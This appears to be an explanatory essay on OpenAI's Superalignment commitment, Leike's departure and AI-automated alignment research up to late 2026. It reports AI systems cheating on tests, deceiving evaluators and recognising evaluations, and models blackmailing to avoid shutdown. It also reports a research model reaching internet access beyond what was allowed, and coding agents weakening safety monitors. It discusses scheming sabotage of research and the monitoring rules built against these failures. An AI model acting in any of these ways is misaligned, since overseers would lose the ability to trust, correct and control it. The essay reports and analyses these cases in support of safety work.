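Even the most generous version ends at 2.5%. Many people took the promise to be much bigger. The law professor Peter Salib, for example, described it in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously* (2024) as 20% of the company's computing resources.

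### What the team received

Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Kahn that the team never got close to 20% of the compute secured as of July 2023. It received a far smaller amount through the company's quarterly budget. Researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but OpenAI's leaders routinely turned the team down. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, relayed the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those who made the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI responded to Kahn's questions.

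Five of the sources said the problem got worse after November 2023. That month OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, fired the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled, Sutskever said he regretted his part in the firing, and Altman returned within days. Sutskever left the board and never came back to work, so the team lost the one member with enough influence to argue for its compute. But one source disagreed about the timing and said the team had had trouble getting compute from the start.

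In an April 2026 New Yorker article that Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI #16* (2026), Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz report that four people who worked on or closely with the team put its share of the company's compute at 1 to 2%. A researcher on the team said most of this compute was on the oldest cluster, with the worst chips. Leike complained to Murati, who told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic.

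These two sets of figures are shares of different totals. Fortune's sources compared the team's compute with what OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and the New Yorker's compared it with the company's total compute, which may have grown after that date. The sources are also anonymous and may overlap, so there may be fewer than ten of them. Still, they agree that the team got very little, and Leike has said publicly that it struggled for compute.

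A share of 1 to 2% doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its promise. In the table, the team would get about that much in the first year if the company planned to leave most of the spending until the end of the four years, in July 2027. The team also might not have been ready for much more at first. Leike said in July 2023 that it still had to work out how to spend the compute wisely. But he also expected to get more if the team found a good use for it, and the refusals are hard to reconcile with that. One of Kahn's sources said the lack of compute held up the team's more ambitious ideas.

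Farrow and Marantz report that the researchers believed OpenAI kept its better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes. In a letter to US senators later in 2024, OpenAI said it had always meant the 20% for safety efforts across the company, not for one team, and that it was keeping the commitment. According to OODA Loop, a member of the team said the company had promised the compute to the team.

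The original announcement partly supports OpenAI. In it, the company set aside the 20% for the problem of aligning superintelligence and said it expected many teams to contribute. But it also described this work as separate from making current models such as ChatGPT safer. If OpenAI now counts all of its safety work towards the 20%, the promise has become much easier to keep.

### Leike's resignation and OpenAI's reply

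Sutskever announced his departure on Tuesday 14 May 2024, and Leike announced his the next day. OpenAI presented GPT-4o that same week, a new model it planned to offer free through ChatGPT. On Friday 17 May, Leike explained his decision in a series of posts on X. Goldman and Kahn (2024) reported in *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's core priorities for quite some time and had finally reached a breaking point.

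Leike wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for the past few months and had sometimes struggled for compute. For years, he said, the company had put "shiny products" ahead of its safety culture and processes. He wanted OpenAI to put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, including their security, monitoring and alignment, and he worried that it was not on course to do so. He didn't criticize the idea of automating alignment research.

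OpenAI told CNN (2024) that it had already begun breaking up the team in the preceding weeks and was moving the members into its various research groups, which it said would help it meet its superalignment goals. About 25 people remained.

Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. The next day he and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, posted a longer answer. They wrote that they weren't yet sure when their models would meet their safety bar for release, and that it was fine if that delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). They also called for rigorous testing, a tight feedback loop and "harmony of safety and capabilities", and promised to continue safety research on different timescales, as quoted in Neowin's *Sam Altman and Greg Brockman issue response to Jan Leike's safety concerns*.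 Kahn took this to mean that OpenAI would focus more on testing the models it was developing and less on theoretical work about future ones.

### Three readings of the record

One reading of these events is that the plan was sound and OpenAI failed to support it, which is close to Leike's own view. Salib defends a version of it, arguing that OpenAI had the best models to study and enormous resources, so people who took the danger seriously would leave only if the company had clearly stopped supporting their work. He adds that Leike and Sutskever could easily have moved to capabilities research if safety work had become unnecessary.

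That argument works better for Leike, who soon resumed similar research at Anthropic, than for Sutskever. Sutskever had tried to remove the chief executive and failed, which was reason enough to leave, and when he left he said he was confident OpenAI would build AGI that was safe and beneficial. The reports of refused compute are stronger evidence that the company let the team down, but they don't show that the plan would have worked with more compute. The team's own results on reward models were poor, and in 2023 it was still waiting for a model that could do useful research.

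Others would say that any plan like this was likely to fail at a company racing to build AI. The entrepreneur Liron Shapira argued for a pause in *OpenAI Wants to Harness AI. It Should Pause Instead* (2023), published in the month of the launch, and critics had already warned that companies would find it hard to put safety first when doing so required a sacrifice. The best evidence for this view is the account of the source who dated the trouble to the start, along with Murati's reported remark that the commitment was never realistic. If both are right, the fight over Altman only made an existing problem worse. Leike himself had described to Filan how pressure might build on a company that holds back a model worth a billion dollars a week because a few experts are still worried, and has to make the same decision again every week.

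But one company's record can't show that failure was inevitable. Most of Fortune's sources said that things got worse after Sutskever lost his influence, so the team might have fared better if the board had never fired Altman. OpenAI could also have published a yearly schedule for the compute, which would have made it harder to justify refusing the team's requests. The plan was still fragile, since the team's access to compute seems to have depended heavily on Sutskever's standing in the company.

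The more favourable reading is that OpenAI was right to spread its safety researchers across the company. Several AI safety experts told The Information that separating the team from the rest of OpenAI's research may have been a mistake from the start, partly because separation can set the two groups against each other. There was a precedent in the work on aligning current models. Leike told Filan that this work had once belonged to his alignment team, but that after ChatGPT's success it had spread to many other teams and probably involved more than a hundred people.

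Customers were waiting for that work, though, whereas Superalignment was for problems that OpenAI didn't have yet. Researchers who join a group with a model to release may find it hard to keep working on such problems. Whether the reorganisation was a good idea therefore depends on how much of their time and compute still went to future systems. OpenAI did not disclose this when it broke up the team. Even a sensible reorganisation in May 2024 would not explain why the company had refused the team's requests for chips for months.

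## June 2024 to December 2026: AI systems begin to do the research

Leike continued the plan at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he wrote that he was more optimistic about alignment than ever and that the automated alignment researcher was near. OpenAI had meanwhile set the broader goal of building an AI system that advances both deep learning and alignment.

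The models that made this possible were trained with reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that an internal project called RLSlow produced its first convincing results in mid-2023. They persuaded him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. Leike had told Filan that summer that other people would supply a smart enough model for his team, and some of the people who did were his colleagues at OpenAI.

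### Alignment scores during 2025

At first the new training made Leike nervous. Many alignment researchers had feared that a model trained by reinforcement learning to act on its own would pick up goals nobody intended and learn to hide them. In early 2025 there were signs of trouble. Claude Sonnet 3.7 cheated on programming tests, OpenAI's o1 often deceived people in evaluations, and most models of that generation would blackmail someone in a test scenario to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote a worried memo to his colleagues at Anthropic, which he later said had not aged well.

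He bases his change of mind mainly on automated auditing. A researcher gives one language model, the auditor, a scenario to investigate, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web. The auditor plays out the scenario with the model being tested and tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a third model judges the transcript. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the Claude models released that May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about as well as Opus 4.5.

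Anthropic used surprisingly ordinary remedies to stop blackmail and similar behaviour: example data, prompts for reinforcement learning and synthetic data for the reward model. From Sonnet 4.5 onwards, the rate of such behaviour was essentially zero.

The models may have scored well because they had learned to recognise tests. Anthropic looked for this inside the network and found a dataset that made Opus 4.5 much more likely to recognise an evaluation. After the company removed the data, the model recognised evaluations less often and misbehaved less, whereas one would expect more misbehaviour if the good scores came from recognising tests. Leike concluded that the effect was real but small, and would not vouch for other companies' models.

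This is encouraging evidence about the models of 2025, but it comes from a company grading its own products with its own models, and Leike calls the method very imperfect. The ease of the repairs is also a reason for concern, since he thinks it would be pretty easy to train an equally capable evil version of Claude. New models still start out with problems. Sam Altman said in August 2026 that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment", as Axios reported in *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

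### What Claude took over

At the start of 2025, Anthropic's alignment researchers wrote most of their code by hand. A year later Claude wrote almost all of it. Claude could also run standard jobs, such as evaluating a model or fine-tuning it on examples, mostly by itself, and it did the auditing and most of the transcript reading. It had been able to pass the alignment team's interview on brainstorming research ideas since Sonnet 3.7.

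These are much the same tasks that Leike said in 2022 filled his team's days. But an informal poll suggests the help was worth less than this implies. Around November 2025, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. If 90 people with the tools do as much as 100 without them, each gets about 11% more done; if 75 do, each gets 33% more done. That range includes the 20% improvement that Byrnes would not call a plan for solving alignment, and is far below the hundredfold gain Leike described to Filan. The tools have improved since, so the poll is best read as a starting point.

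### Research that is hard to judge

Leike's title refers to what happens once people can no longer follow what a model is doing. Researchers can now read a transcript and see what went wrong. If they couldn't, he writes, improving a model would feel like raising its score on a test that nobody can look at or fully trust.

Anthropic has also made little progress on what Leike calls hard fuzzy tasks, which have no clear way to tell a good answer from a bad one. It aimed its scalable oversight research at them for a good part of 2025. Leike doesn't know why this failed, but his best guess is that the fuzzy tasks for which Anthropic has human labels don't benefit from reasoning, so methods that help a model reason about them add nothing.

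Alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task, which seems to make it difficult to automate, but Leike argues that researchers have found ways to measure large parts of it. PGR measures progress on weak-to-strong generalization, and auditing scores measure the alignment of models before release. Researchers can also have AI attackers test the safeguards meant to contain an untrustworthy model and count how often the attackers succeed. For other parts of the research, people could write a grading rubric and tighten it each time a model learns to exploit it.

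That leaves research taste, the judgement of which questions are worth pursuing. Leike suggests letting models try many ideas, filtering the results, and having models replicate the most interesting findings several times. He also says that taste takes up only a small fraction of his team's time. This offers limited reassurance, because a researcher can decide in an afternoon what to do for the next six months, and the value of those months depends on that decision.

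Joe Carlsmith worked through the same problem in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, and sorts research by how people judge it:

- In "number-go-up" research, people ask whether a measurement improved. Much capabilities research is like this.
- In normal science, they ask whether a result is interesting, whether a hypothesis fits the data and what it predicts. Carlsmith puts most experimental alignment research here, and mathematics too.
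- In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they have no experiment or proof to rely on and can only think it over.

He is fairly optimistic about automating experimental alignment research, because people have a good record of judging normal science. They have a much worse record with conceptual questions, which make up some of alignment research. So he would automate the experimental part first and use it to test methods for judging the rest. A huge number of AI-run experiments could show, for example, how well AI assistance helps people evaluate work beyond their expertise, or how reliably a model that behaves well on tasks people can check also behaves well on tasks they can't.

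Leike and Carlsmith largely agree about where to start. But Carlsmith's classification supports Wasil's 2022 objection that capabilities research would be easier to automate because it has more metrics to improve. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the need for fuzzy judgement also holds back capabilities research and the other sciences, which gives companies a commercial reason to solve the problem. However, he cautions that if the solution arrives only after AI has automated most capabilities research, alignment researchers may have lost the time they needed.

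Carlsmith's argument changes if the AI is scheming, that is, deliberately working against its developers to gain power. A scheming system could sabotage its alignment research, or hold back good ideas while doing excellent work on everything else. Its success in other sciences would then be little evidence of success in alignment, and reviewers would have to catch planted errors as well as honest ones. He would prefer to prevent or detect scheming, and he finds the idea of getting trustworthy research out of a known schemer quite scary.

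A commenter under Leike's essay raised a problem that doesn't require any bad intent. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model, or of a few similar models, tend to make the same ones. Suppose a reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw 20% of the time. Three reviewers who err independently will all miss it

$$0.2 \times 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.8\%$$

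of the time. Three who always err together will miss it 20% of the time, so the second and third add nothing. Replication, Leike's safeguard for interesting results, would catch flukes but not a mistake that every copy makes.

The commenter also doubted that anyone could check the fuzzy judgements separately. A model writing a large program decides what to plot, how to arrange the code and which odd results to mention, and people can't practically review all of these choices. As models surpass human ability, there will also be fewer human examples to base such judgements on.

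This objection seems right, and Leike's essay doesn't answer it. Experiments provide some protection, because a method that fails will often fail visibly no matter how many models rated it highly. Models from rival companies might also help, though they are trained on similar data and may share some blind spots. The danger is therefore greatest in conceptual work, where people already have the most trouble.

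### OpenAI's automated researcher

After OpenAI broke up its Superalignment team, it came to describe its approach to safety as iterative deployment, which means putting a system into limited use, finding out how it fails and fixing those failures before going further. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one case, in which staff trying out a model built for very long tasks saw failures that none of OpenAI's tests had caught. The company suspended access, built new tests from those failures, added monitoring that covers the whole task, and then restored limited access.

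This differs in emphasis from the Superalignment team's work on future systems. Learning from use works well when failures are visible and people can recover from them, but it helps less with a system whose mistakes people can't recognise.

OpenAI kept the idea of automating research but broadened it. In October 2025, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, Altman set a deadline of September 2026 for an AI research assistant at the level of an intern and March 2028 for a full AI researcher. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that it had met the first deadline. It defines an "intern" as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled person a few days.

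By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day the research staff worked. That figure measures only time worked, regardless of results. People had to step in at least once on over half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that agents completed successfully, and high-level planning made up a tiny part of what the agents wrote. People still chose the research priorities and decided which results to follow up.

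OpenAI published newer figures on 18 November in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the main ones:

| Research task | Share completed without human help |
|---|---|
| Would take a person 2 to 4 hours | 23% in March, 46% in October |
| Would take a person 4 to 8 hours | 13% in March, 35% in October |
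| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79%, August to mid-October |
| Writing code that runs models for users | 25%, August to mid-October |

Success rates at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI warned that researchers may have changed which tasks they hand over, so some of the rise may not come from better models. If researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the true gain would be larger. But the agents failed or needed help on more than half of the tasks that would take a person an afternoon, so the "intern" still needs close supervision.

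In a hypothetical survey, the median researcher would have given up 40% of the team's headcount to keep the best coding agents. That implies a gain of about 67% per person, by the same arithmetic as for Anthropic's managers. The two surveys covered different companies, but the increase over a year is plausible.

More work per person doesn't necessarily mean faster research. Grendel1209 (2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong user, read OpenAI's November charts as showing that agent use had risen sharply since July while the number of experiments per researcher had almost levelled off. One likely reason is a shortage of compute, which OpenAI had already said could become a more important limit as others eased. That would support Leike's 2022 argument that automation would do less for capabilities than for alignment. But his own team's alignment research is also largely experimental, so a shortage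 of compute would slow it too.

### How much of the automated work is alignment

Under OpenAI's 2022 plan, AI systems would mainly do alignment research. The company now describes alignment as one use of a general research system, and says that an automated AI researcher "can also be an automated safety or alignment researcher". How the company divides the work will largely determine whether this amounts to the original plan or to what its critics feared.

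In its September figures, OpenAI sorted its agents' work by stage, from deciding what to do, through writing code and running experiments, to reporting the results. The figures don't separate safety research from capabilities research, so an agent that debugs a training run counts the same whether the run is meant to make a model more honest or better at mathematics.

The November figures show that contributions to safety and alignment, counted in working weeks, rose by 77% between January and September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any research area OpenAI tracked. EconoTimes reports that OpenAI attributed the rise to new hires, staff who moved into safety, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. The rise is a good sign, but the tally roughly measures where people directed their effort, not what the agents did, and the growth rate doesn't show how large a share safety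 had to begin with. Leike's list of tasks for Claude similarly covers Anthropic's alignment team without comparing it to the rest of the company.

OpenAI released one set of figures about compute. On 7 August it restricted work on Astra, its most capable class of model, because early evidence suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. In the following week the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra fell by 59.2%, but the number assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that Astra had been using roughly a quarter of these chips and that the total fell by only about 2%.

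The freed chips went mostly to training and experiments on other models, so this was not the shift of compute towards alignment that Leike had hoped for. Some of those experiments may have been for safety, but OpenAI didn't say. Restricting one model does not move compute to alignment unless somebody decides to move it there.

### Departures, pauses and a shelved model

OpenAI kept losing safety researchers after Leike left. Schulman, who co-wrote the 2022 plan, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 to concentrate on alignment, though he wrote at the time that OpenAI's leaders had been committed to the subject. That month Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI's governance team in the spring, told Fortune that only about 16 of some 30 people working on AGI safety remained. By early October 2026, David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had quit and called its culture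 "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

In the same period OpenAI made some decisions that slowed its work and probably cost it money. It suspended reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026. In September it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to Reuters, OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short in alignment tests, and The Wall Street Journal had heard that it showed more deception and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. *Managing frontier AI risk* explains that OpenAI also stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet that it was not supposed to have.

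These decisions are hard to reconcile with the simplest version of Leike's complaint, that products always come first. A company that cared only about products would have released GPT-6.1 Astra and dealt with the complaints. But the pauses came after something had already gone wrong, and they were short. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Robinson saw far more of the company than outsiders can, but one person's parting verdict is limited evidence about a large organisation, and the same applies to Schulman's kinder verdict.

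OpenAI has also addressed some of what critics asked for in 2022 and 2023. Wasil had wanted it to say in advance what would make it stop. Fortune (2026) reported that under rules OpenAI announced in August, automated monitors must alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. Staff must then pause the run unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. Frontier training now takes place without live internet access. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI said that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. It admitted that a full safety case, like those required in aviation or nuclear power, was still a goal.

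The monitoring has to work even if the agents interfere with it. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI disclosed on 20 October that two of its internal coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic AI behaviour. Leike warned in 2022 that an AI doing alignment research would be in a position to shape its successors. This incident was much smaller, but it shows that research agents can damage safety work in practice, whatever the cause.

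Most of these rules cover how to run a training job safely and don't settle when OpenAI should decline to build a stronger model. In a September essay, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer" (quoted in The Next Web, *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*). He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. Kahn (2026) noted in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that OpenAI published the essay on the same weekend as its figures on how fast it was automating research.

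OpenAI has so far responded by asking for common rules. Altman, Brockman and the company have proposed limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. At each limit, developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), they argue that a company that holds back alone loses ground to its competitors, and they want the first check to test how well people can monitor a model. They have not yet said where the first limit should be or what a developer would have to do to pass.
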